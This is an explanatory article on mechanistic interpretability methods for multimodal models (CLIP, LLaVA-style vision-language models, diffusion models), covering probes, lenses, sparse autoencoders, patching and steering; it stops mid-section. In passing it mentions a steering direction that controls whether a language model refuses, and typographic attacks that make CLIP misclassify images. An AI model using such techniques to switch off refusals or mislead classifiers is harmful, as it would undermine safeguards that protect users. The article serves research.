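# Gaps Between Language-Model and Multimodal Interpretability, and Their Effects on Safety Editing and Debugging

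## What are the models, and which interpretability tools are at issue?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers run a trained network on some input, record the numbers inside it, change a few of them, and work out from the results which parts do what. They developed most of their methods on text-only language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

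Many models now handle images as well as text. Some match photographs with captions, some answer questions about an image, and some generate an image from a written prompt. Developers want to understand how these models work internally so that they can make them refuse harmful requests, remove their ability to draw certain things, stop them from repeating a wrong fact, or at least trace the causes of their failures. Interpretability has made some progress on each of these goals for text. Whether its methods still work with images depends a good deal on the kind of model.

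### Three families of model

A contrastive model turns an image, such as a photograph of a cat, into a single vector, a list of numbers that serves as a position in space. CLIP, the best-known contrastive model, has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. Training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a training set of 400 million image-caption pairs. To classify the cat photograph, a user writes captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the one whose vector is closest to the photograph's. CLIP provides only these similarity scores and cannot generate text.

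A vision-language model answers in words. In LLaVA, a typical design, an image encoder (often CLIP's) cuts a photograph into small square patches and produces a vector for each. A small connecting network converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same format as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the image tokens in one sequence with the question "What animal is this?" and writes "cat". A picture 336 pixels square, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, yields 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens, while the question yields only a handful of tokens.

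Image generators work in the other direction, turning words such as "a photograph of a cat" into a picture. The common type is the diffusion model. During training, a program adds random noise to a real picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture, the amount of noise and the caption. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this for tens of steps until it has a picture of a cat. The early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely studied generator, predict the noise with a U-Net, a network of image filters that shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and then expands it again. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a diffusion transformer, which treats patches of the picture as tokens, much as a language model treats words.

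These families are becoming less distinct. Unified models, for example, both read and generate images within one transformer. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) left these models out of *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* because they knew of no mechanistic studies of them.

### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the architecture of nearly all language models, of most image encoders and of the newer image generators. It works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one; in a picture, it is a patch. Every token starts as a vector and passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts, an attention module and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Both parts add their output to the vector they received. If h is the vector on entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

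h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Transformers are comparatively easy to analyze mainly because researchers can measure how much a single component contributed to this sum and test what would have happened without it.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention module contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for every token and a key vector for every available token. It scores each pair by how well the query and key match, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to add a mixture of information from the available tokens to each token. In a vision-language model, this lets the position where the answer will appear draw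 on the patches that show the cat. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys from another. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion uses cross-attention to incorporate its prompt. The queries come from the partly formed image and the keys from the words, so a region where an ear is forming can take up information from the word "cat".

MLP blocks work on each position separately. They lengthen the vector, apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compress the result. In language models, attention mostly moves information between positions, while MLP blocks transform it and often supply stored facts.

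All the intermediate vectors that a given input produces are activations. The weights, by contrast, stay the same from input to input.

### Reading activations

Suppose someone wants to know whether layer 12 of a vision-language model contains the information that there is a cat in the photograph. They can run thousands of labelled photographs through the model, save the layer-12 activation h each time, and fit a small classifier

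ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where the matrix W and the vector b come from training, and g turns the result into a probability of "cat". This is a linear probe. If it does well on new photographs, the information is there, in a form that a linear function can pick out. The evidence is correlational. Later layers may never use the information, and the probe may have learned to detect sofas. One partial safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If that probe does nearly as well, the first one's accuracy says little about the model.

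The logit lens needs no training. A language model ends by multiplying its last residual-stream vector by a matrix U, which gives a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer:

logits = Uh

If "cat" ranks first two-thirds of the way through the network, the answer was already recoverable at that depth. U fits the format of the final layer, but earlier layers may use a different one, which can make the results there less reliable. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. Both lenses are correlational, for the same reason as the probe.

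A probe can find only what its user thought of looking for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get a list of concepts out of the model without naming them in advance. Single neurons are a poor place to look, since many respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so they have to share. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary D:

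z = ReLU(Wh + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

Here z lists how strongly each feature is active, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all feature strengths, and the constant λ sets how strongly training favours sparsity. An activation with 4,096 entries might have a dictionary of 32,768 features, with about a hundred active at once. Ideally, the active features for the cat photograph would include "fur", "whiskers" and "indoors".

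People or other models choose those names by looking at the inputs that most activate a feature, so the names also rest on correlation. Barez and colleagues report that two training runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which features from language models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A readable feature may therefore reflect something about the data and reveal very little about what the network learned.

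### Intervening on activations

To show cause, one has to change something. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation with one from another run and measures how the output changes. Here is the cat example with invented numbers. On the original photograph, the model gives the correct answer, "cat", a probability of 0.80; this is the clean run. The researcher then blurs the cat beyond recognition, and on this corrupted run the probability falls to 0.05. Finally, the researcher runs the blurred picture again but copies in one activation from the clean run, say the output of one layer at one token, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The probability comes out at 0.45. The share of the loss that this activation recovers is

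(0.45 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 53%

Restoring an early activation also restores whatever later layers compute from it, so the shares of different activations overlap and can add up to well over 100%. The 53% therefore doesn't mean that 53% of the cat is located at that spot. The direction of the swap also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. The two tests can give different results when a network has a backup route.

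A steering vector is a cruder intervention, and often a more practical one. The usual recipe is to average the activations over examples with the desired behaviour and subtract the average over examples without it:

v = mean(h, with) − mean(h, without)

While the model runs, one then replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. If adding v reliably changes a behaviour, the direction has a causal influence on it. The best-known example is a direction that controls whether a language model refuses a request.

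Changing a model's answer by patching a direction does not show that the model normally uses that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a counterexample in which the patched direction had two components. One tracked the concept but did not affect the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching let the signal from the first component activate the second, which changed the answer through a pathway that the unmodified model never uses. Editing sparse-autoencoder features carries a further risk, because replacing h with its reconstruction disturbs the model even if no feature is edited. Using h + D(z′ − z) instead, where z′ holds the edited feature strengths, adds only the intended change and preserves the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

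### From parts to mechanisms

A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that together reproduce a behaviour. The standard example handles repetition. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model should predict C. One attention head writes onto each token a trace of the token before it. A second head, in a later layer, uses those traces to find the token that followed the earlier B, and raises the score of C. Researchers look for such circuits by patching connections one at a time, or by estimating the effect of every patch at once from gradients. The claim is causal, and it can fail in two ways: the rest of the network may be able to do the job without the circuit, or the circuit may not manage alone. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. (Circuit analysis, as it happens, began with image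 classifiers and moved to language later.)

Attention heads and whole MLP blocks are coarse units, however, and a transcoder offers finer ones. It looks like a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing an activation it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input:

MLP(h) ≈ Dz + b, with z = ReLU(Wh + c)

The loss has the same two terms, with the MLP's true output as the target. Each feature now reads from one direction and writes to another, so one can compute how much an active feature contributes to a later one. The contribution is roughly the active feature's strength multiplied by the overlap between what it writes and what the later feature reads, after attention has carried that output to the right position. An attribution graph shows these contributions for a single input. For the question about the photograph, one might hope to see a chain from a "whiskers"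 feature through a "cat" feature to the output word "cat".

Attribution graphs provide more than correlations but do not establish causes, so a graph is best treated as a causal hypothesis to be tested by intervening on the real model. The contributions in a graph are exact within a substitute model that replaces MLP blocks with transcoders, freezes attention patterns as they were on that input, and corrects for the remaining error. The substitute is much less faithful without the freezing and corrections. In an 18-layer language model, a substitute of this kind, using transcoders that span several layers, matched the original model's top prediction on only about half of the test prompts.

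### A reference point from text

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a language model stores facts. Most later work on images compares its results with theirs. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the run by adding noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), then restored clean activations at one place after another. This form of patching is called causal tracing.

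Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer-15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the outputs of middle-layer MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring the lower layers stopped helping when the team froze the MLP blocks in their corrupted state, but freezing attention had no such effect. They concluded that middle-layer MLP blocks recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the sentence. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar structure in GPT-J, another model.

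This finding was influential, but it should now be treated as history. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that researchers in practice restore a band of neighbouring layers at once (ten, in its illustration), so the method is less precise than references to a single layer suggest. It also found that the place where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. By 2026, Barez and colleagues were treating localisation as a useful first step that does not show how a model computes anything. The finer tools that came afterwards need a lot of computing. A set of cross-layer transcoders for a model of 9 billion parameters took about 3,844 hours on high-end H100 chips. These tools also don't always beat simpler ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that on a benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, plain steering vectors scored 84.5 and a sparse-autoencoder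 version scored 42.3, though the two used different layers. Interpretability methods work best on text, but even there they have these limitations.

### Three assumptions that images strain

The tools above rely on some convenient properties of text. One is that tokens roughly correspond to words. Causal tracing could add noise to exactly the tokens that spell "Space Needle", and the logit lens returns words because the model's output is words. A patch of the cat photograph, which may show half an ear and some wallpaper, has no entry in the vocabulary. The cat covers perhaps 150 patches, and the image encoder's attention has already mixed information between patches by the time the language model receives them, so patches of bare floor may carry traces of the cat. "The last token of the subject" therefore has no obvious counterpart in an image. CLIP and the image generators have no output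 vocabulary, so the logit lens in its current form has nothing to project onto.

Patching also relies on matched counterfactual inputs, which are pairs that differ only in the thing under study. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines the method by a clean prompt, a counterfactual prompt and a target position whose activation is swapped. Such pairs are easy to make in text. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" leaves every other position lined up, as long as both words take up the same number of tokens. In a photo of a cat on a mat, replacing the cat with a dog also changes the outline, the shadow and the visible part of the mat, and the image patch that showed an ear now shows wall. Any of these changes could be responsible for the effect of swapping an activation.

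The review *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* describes two usual ways around this. Researchers either add random noise to the picture or build semantic image pairs, in which they edit one concept and try to leave the rest alone. Noise is easy to add, but it can push the network into states that no ordinary photograph would produce. The review notes that researchers often prefer swapping words to adding noise in text for a similar reason. Semantic pairs avoid much of that problem, but they depend on how clean the edit is.

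The last convenience is that a language model produces its answer in one forward pass, a single trip through the layers, and gives the next word a probability that can be read directly. Treating an answer as one pass is a simplification even for text, because a long answer takes many passes and most circuit methods explain one token at a time. Vision-language models largely keep this convenience, at least for one-word answers. CLIP also needs only one pass through each encoder, but its score for "cat" means little until someone chooses other captions to compare it with.

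The assumption does not hold for image generators. The same network runs at every denoising step, and each step's output is part of the next step's input, so a patch at step 5 changes the input to every later step. A 30-layer network that runs for 50 steps has 1,500 combinations of layer and step to test, compared with 30 for a single pass. The final output is also a picture, which does not come with a probability of "cat". To get a number for the formula, researchers have to ask a person to judge the picture or run a second model on it, often CLIP, and that model's mistakes become part of the measurement.

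## Can image tokens inside a language model be read as words?

A photograph of a cat enters LLaVA's language model as 576 image tokens. Each is a vector the same length as a word vector, so researchers can ask which word it is closest to. The answer depends heavily on what they compare the tokens with, and changing the comparison more than doubled the share of tokens they could put into words. There is less evidence on whether the model relies on what those words describe.

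### Why an image token need not match a word

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, and every word token starts out as one of a fixed set of input vectors. An image token can start anywhere, because the connecting network can output any vector of the right length. Training does not push it towards a word either. In the simplest recipe, developers freeze the image encoder and the language model and adjust only the connecting network, so as to minimise

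−Σ log p(next caption word | image tokens, earlier words)

This loss depends only on the caption. If a vector that resembles no word makes the right caption more likely, training will favour that vector. Image tokens also often have ten to a hundred times the magnitude of word vectors, and as a group they tend to be separated from text by an offset known as the modality gap.

A very simple connection between an image encoder and a language model is enough for the model to caption images. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) paired each of three image encoders with each of three frozen language models and trained only a three-layer network between them. Captions from the nine pairings averaged 6.0 on a 10-point quality scale, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images. The pairings with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without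 any text, still scored about 4.4. Earlier researchers used only a single matrix as the connection.

### Three readers, one scheme

The common methods for reading an image token all start with the token's vector h at some layer and a list of candidate descriptions, each with a reference vector r. They compute a score f(h, r) for every candidate and return the few descriptions with the highest scores. The methods differ in which candidates they use and how they score them.

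| Reader | Reference vectors | Score | What it returns | Image tokens readable, average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-embedding comparison | The starting vector of each vocabulary entry | Cosine similarity | A word or piece of one | 32% |
| Logit lens | The output matrix's vector for each vocabulary entry | Inner product | A word or piece of one | 24% |
| LatentLens | Vectors of words inside real phrases, from eight layers | Cosine similarity | A word with its phrase | 68% |

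(Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths.)

Researchers were comparing image tokens with input embeddings by 2021, but the logit lens later became the more common tool. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to LLaVA 1.5 on 170 photographs with one fairly large object each. At the best layer for each photograph, 23.7% of the patches on the object gave its correct class, compared with only 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B. In LLaVA, that layer was usually about three-quarters of the way through the network. The method's success was surprising because LLaVA had not been trained to predict a next word at image positions. Some readings were more specific than the label. For example, a patterned sweater gave "diam", presumably for "diamond", and "cross".

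It now looks partly like an artefact of the logit lens that image tokens seemed to turn gradually into words through the model's layers in these results. Even on text, the logit lens is less reliable in early layers, and it favours the word that would come next. For example, on a picture of the written word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", while LatentLens returned "couch".

Even in late layers, punctuation and function words can hide an image token's content. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes patches that the logit lens decoded as commas, "a" or "in". After the researchers removed a direction associated with text in general, the lens decoded patches as words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". The tuned lens did not solve the problem. When Krojer and colleagues trained it on the image tokens of four pairings, the share of readable tokens rose by 1.8 percentage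 points in one and fell in the other three.

### LatentLens

A word's vector changes with its context. In "building with many stories", the vector for "stories" reflects floors rather than tales after a few layers. LatentLens compares image tokens with these context-dependent vectors. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short captions from Visual Genome, a dataset of described image regions, through each language model. They saved the word vectors at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer. For each image token, they looked up the five most similar saved vectors from any of those layers. The token for a patch of a church tower, for example, matched "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

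To measure how often such matches made sense, the researchers sampled 100 patches and used GPT-5 as a judge. They gave it the five matching words and the photograph, with a red box around the patch and its immediate neighbours. They left out the words' phrases because including them had made GPT-5's verdicts less consistent. A token counted as readable if at least one word fitted. They also labelled 1,020 cases by hand. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 84.4% of these, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

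The 15 models were the nine pairings and six existing models. Most of the pairings had readable shares of 60–85% at every layer. The existing models varied much more, from an average of 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The low scores were due in large part to the search method. In a note added in November 2026, the team explained that a few saved vectors had become the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension removed these hubs, and the readable share in the three worst-affected models was then roughly 50–80% across all layers.

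Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) support the main result in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, with a method that needs no caption collection. They looked for the attention heads that vision-language models use to read text in pictures. Disabling the top 10% of heads on their measure destroyed this ability. When they redirected those heads to a bird's wing, the model output "feathers". They then summed the heads' weights into one matrix L and applied the logit lens to Lh instead of the hidden state h. This gave sensible words from the language model's input onward. The method scored 40.5 points higher than the original LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and about the same on the other models they tested. The two projects share an author and judge results in a similar way, so they are not fully independent.

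The most unexpected finding of *LatentLens* is that image tokens at the input of the language model usually had their nearest text neighbours in its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than near the input. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. Their explanation is that a word starts with the same vector in every sentence and needs several layers to take in its context, whereas the image encoder has already added context to each patch. Image tokens also change less than text tokens as they pass through the language model. In the frozen models, a text token's cosine similarity to its starting vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while an image token's often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the leap was shorter, to layer 4, and image tokens changed a good deal more.

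Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that does not depend on nearest neighbours in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which image tokens skip the early layers. The average benchmark score was 53.3 when image tokens entered at layer 5, slightly above the original model's 52.7, and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. The early layers therefore seem to do little useful processing of image tokens. This complicates the older view, based largely on the logit lens, that images and text align only in middle to late layers.

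### How generous is "readable"?

The 68% figure comes from a lenient test, which counts an image token as readable if any one of five words matches in any of three ways. If the patch shows the cat's face, "whiskers" would be a concrete match because they are visible there. "Cosy" could pass as an abstract match, and "sofa" as a global one if there is a sofa elsewhere in the photograph. The global category is especially lenient because the word need not describe the patch. Still, concrete matches made up about 65–75% of the total, so the looser categories do not account for most of the result. With a connecting network that had completed only 100 of its 12,000 training steps, 11.7% of image tokens were readable, which gives a rough idea of how often the judge would accept a token by chance.

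Fan and colleagues found a much lower rate with a stricter test. They compared image tokens with input embeddings and checked whether the five nearest words included the exact label that human annotators had given the object. About 2% of the tokens on labelled objects passed at the input, rising to around 10% after layer 7. The difference from 68% is due partly to the weaker reading method and partly to the criterion. The criterion is arguably too harsh, because a token from a patch of ear that reads as "furry" would fail.

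The choice of captions matters too. A nearest-neighbour search always returns a match, but only from what is in the collection. Visual Genome mostly describes everyday objects, which may be one reason why nouns made up 45–50% of the matches. Krojer and colleagues warn that specialised scientific images may fare worse. The collection's size matters less. In three pairings, 1% of the saved vectors gave a readable share of 67.3%, compared with 71.6% for all of them.

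The individual words are less reliable than the overall share of readable tokens. Retraining one connecting network from a different random seed left the share almost unchanged, but on average only 2.5 of a token's five nearest words stayed the same. Training the network only to help answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture had a larger effect, lowering the readable share by 34 points. The words that still fitted were mostly generic ones such as "upper" and "background". Readability therefore depends partly on training with captions, and other training may produce image tokens that words can't describe well.

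### Is the readable content used?

LatentLens finds resemblances without changing anything inside the model. Krojer and colleagues say they do not know whether what it reads influences the model's behaviour. They tried deleting readable and unreadable tokens to compare the effects, but considered the results too preliminary to report. Their caption scores give some reason for caution, because the DINOv2 pairings were about as readable as the others but produced much worse captions.

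Neo and colleagues found a case in which readable image tokens did not affect the model's description. In a picture of apples, some background tokens decoded as numbers, possibly a count of the apples. Replacing these tokens with an average image token left the description unchanged. The numbers still appeared in the logit lens after the replacement, so the language model had probably added them during its own processing.

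Larger deletions show that the model uses the part of the picture that shows an object. Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens covering a small object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576. LLaVA 1.5 then failed to mention 72% of the objects it had previously named, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that three models depend on object tokens in a similar way, more for locating an object than for classifying it. Fan and colleagues deleted the roughly 30% of tokens that barely varied from picture to picture and lay far from any text. The average score rose from 52.7 to 53.7, whereas deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. Because these tests remove everything a token carries, they can't show that the model used the part that a reader had translated into a word.

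Editing a single concept comes closer. Feucht and colleagues ran their matrix approximately in reverse to find a direction v for a word such as "tractor". They then changed every image token h, at every layer, to

h − λv(tractor) + αλv(revolver)

where λ measures how much of the "tractor" direction h contains, so tokens without a tractor stay nearly the same. Qwen3-VL-8B went on to describe a surreal revolver built to look like a full-sized classic car, apparently to account for the wheels and licence plate that remained. Tests on 256 images confirmed that such edits could replace concepts without badly disrupting the rest of the description. This is good evidence that the directions can control what the model reports. It is weaker evidence about normal operation, because the replacement had to be several times stronger than the original (α was 4 in this example), and a strong edit can work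 through a route that the model does not ordinarily use.

Image tokens can also contain information that the model fails to use. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects. For a yellow car, their probe checks at each layer whether "yellow" ranks above other colours in the logit-lens readings of the car's tokens, even if it isn't the top word overall. Ranking made the probe much more sensitive than one based on the word's probability. A second probe checks that the tokens locate the car. When the models answered wrongly, both kinds of evidence were present in an estimated 84.4% of cases for LLaVA-1.6 and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. After allowing for probe errors, the estimated shares were at least 77.5% and 61.0%, though these bounds depend on an assumption about how the probes behave on noisy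 images.

They also increased the attention that text tokens paid to the object's image tokens. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found the evidence and 12% of those where they had not. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained. Evidence that a trained probe can extract may still be in a form that the model cannot easily use. (Detecting invented objects with the logit lens, a related application, comes up in the section on diagnosing errors.)

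### When the question comes first

In LLaVA and many similar models, the image comes before the question. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the image tokens have the same content whatever the user asks. Putting the question first lets it affect the image tokens.

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) tested this arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, mainly on simple pictures of coloured shapes. After a question such as "What shape is left of the green square?", a linear probe could predict from a shape's image tokens whether that shape was the one being asked about. In Qwen, the probe's accuracy started near chance (50%) and peaked in the middle to late layers. It stayed at chance when the prompt was empty or only described the shapes.

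Each steering vector was the average difference between an object's tokens when the object was relevant and when it was not. Adding one to the tokens of a blue cross could make Qwen count two green shapes when there was only one. Adding the vectors changed about 60% of correct answers in the counting task and nearly all in the yes/no and spatial tasks. Random vectors were consistently less effective. Vectors from one task usually worked on another, and those made from artificial pictures also worked on photographs, although the photograph set contained only 100 images.

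The prompt's wording also changed the visual details. Telling the model to focus on shape strengthened the shape component of the image tokens much more than the colour component, and telling it to focus on colour did the reverse. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's tokens partway through the network, the model became less confident in the correct answer, so later processing of those tokens contributes to the output.

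So when the text precedes the image, a description of an image token obtained with one prompt may not hold for another. Someone reading image tokens as words could also easily miss the relevance signal, since no vocabulary entry means "the object this question is about".

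## Which parts of CLIP can be described in words?

The logit lens does not work on CLIP, but the model's text encoder offers a more flexible way to interpret its components. Researchers can compare what a component adds to the final image vector with any sentence. The resulting labels are fairly good for colours, letters, animals and places, but poor for relations and negation.

### What contrastive training provides

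Training uses batches of N images with their captions. Let xᵢ be the vector of image i and tⱼ the vector of caption j, both scaled to length 1, so that their inner product is their cosine similarity. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(xᵢ·tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·tⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption out of the batch. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect that probability. A second term does the same for picking the right image for each caption. The loss is low whenever the right caption is clearly closer to the image than the others are, even if it is not very close.

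The research post *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* describes CLIP's shared image-text space as a source of "free" labels for the image encoder. Language models have no real equivalent, since the logit lens can return "Seoul" but not "photo taken in Seoul, South Korea".

### Splitting up the image vector

CLIP's transformer image encoder adds one extra token, the class token, to the patches. A matrix P turns the class token's last vector into the image vector. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that this last vector is a running sum:

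image vector = P·(start) + Σ P·(attention outputs) + Σ P·(MLP outputs)

with both sums running over the layers. (A rescaling step before P complicates this slightly, but for any one image it can go into the terms.) Attention outputs split further, by head and by token. Through head h in layer l, token i contributes

c(i, l, h) = P·a·W·zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, W is the head's matrix, and a is the attention weight. Summing over tokens gives the head's total contribution. Summing over heads and layers instead gives one patch's contribution.

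Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over a large set of images. Doing this to every MLP block of a ViT-L model lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from 75.25% to 74.12%. Averaging the attention outputs of all but the last four layers also had little effect on accuracy, which left the 64 heads in those four layers to explain.

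The TextSpan algorithm labels an attention head with sentences from a pool of 3,498, most of them general image descriptions from ChatGPT. It computes the inner product of every sentence with the head's contributions for many images, and picks the sentence whose inner products vary most from image to image. It then removes that sentence's direction from the contributions and from the other sentences, and repeats, so that each new sentence explains variation that the earlier ones missed.

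One head's top sentences were "A photo with the letter V" and the same sentence with F, D, T and X. Other heads' sentences described shapes, colours, textures, numbers of objects or places. Keeping only the part of each head's output along the directions of its 60 sentences, and replacing the rest with its average, gave an accuracy of 72.77%. This is stronger evidence for the sentences as a set of directions than for the name given to any particular head. Random directions also preserved some accuracy, though less than the sentences did.

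Patch contributions provide a separate check. In a geography head, the patches that contributed most to "Photo taken in Paris, France" showed the Eiffel Tower. Object outlines based on patch contributions had an average overlap of 54.5% with the true outlines, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

Many heads can't be described by a single property. Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, labelled each late head in six CLIP models with one property, then checked by hand whether at least three of the sentences describing the head fitted that label. The share of heads that passed ranged from 14.5% in a small model to 56.2% in a large one.

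### Removing one head

Suppose only four heads in an image encoder mattered, and CLIP is used to match a photograph of a cat in a dog park to one of two captions. Each number is invented and represents the inner product of a head's contribution with a caption's vector.

| Head | "a photo of a cat" | "a photo of a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Texture | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Colour | 0.02 | 0.01 |
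| Setting | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The table shows that CLIP picks "dog" because of the setting head. If that head's average contribution over many photographs is 0.05 for both captions, replacing its output with the average gives scores of 0.23 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog". (Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the image vector, but this rescales both scores equally.) Gandelsman and colleagues removed location heads to reduce real errors of this kind, as the section on diagnosing errors discusses.

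This removal changes less in the model than activation patching does. It takes the head's direct contribution out of the final sum but leaves alone what later layers computed from the head's output.

### Neurons, whole vectors and other encoders

An older approach described single neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied a version of CLIP whose image encoder was a ResNet, a network of image filters. They looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most and generated artificial ones that activated it even more. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Activating this neuron with written text could make CLIP classify a dog as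 a piggy bank. Using text to mislead the model became known as a typographic attack.

The same team found that CLIP could often identify photographs from San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was represented by a direction across many neurons. Some neurons also behaved differently at medium and strong activation, so the images that activated them most strongly showed only part of their behaviour.

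Both the 2021 neurons and TextSpan are now history, but later work has kept their basic ideas. One branch describes whole image vectors. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) approximates an image vector as a weighted sum of a few word vectors, which gives a short list such as "cat", "sofa" and "indoors". Another looks for smaller units. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) labels pairs of a neuron and a head, because ResNet versions have so few heads that each one encodes several concepts. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, the TextSpan team described what a neuron contributes by way of later attention heads, and used the descriptions to generate images that fool the model. (Sparse autoencoders, the other main source of smaller units, are the subject of the next section.)

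*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) finds a head's main directions without images, by decomposing its weight matrix, and then labels them. At least one of the original findings seems robust, because Basile and colleagues (2025) also found heads in CLIP's late layers that read letters, according to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026).

Encoders trained without captions have no text space in which to describe their components. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) addresses this by learning a linear map from each component's contribution into CLIP's space. The resulting labels depend partly on CLIP, including its biases. Generative models can be described using their own vocabulary instead, as *Head Pursuit* (2025) does for specialised heads in language models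 and vision-language models.

### The modality gap

Comparing image vectors with text vectors is less straightforward than it looks, because the two occupy different regions of the shared space. The usual measure of this modality gap is the distance between their averages:

gap = ‖μ_img − μ_txt‖

where μ_img is the mean of the image vectors and μ_txt the mean of the text vectors.

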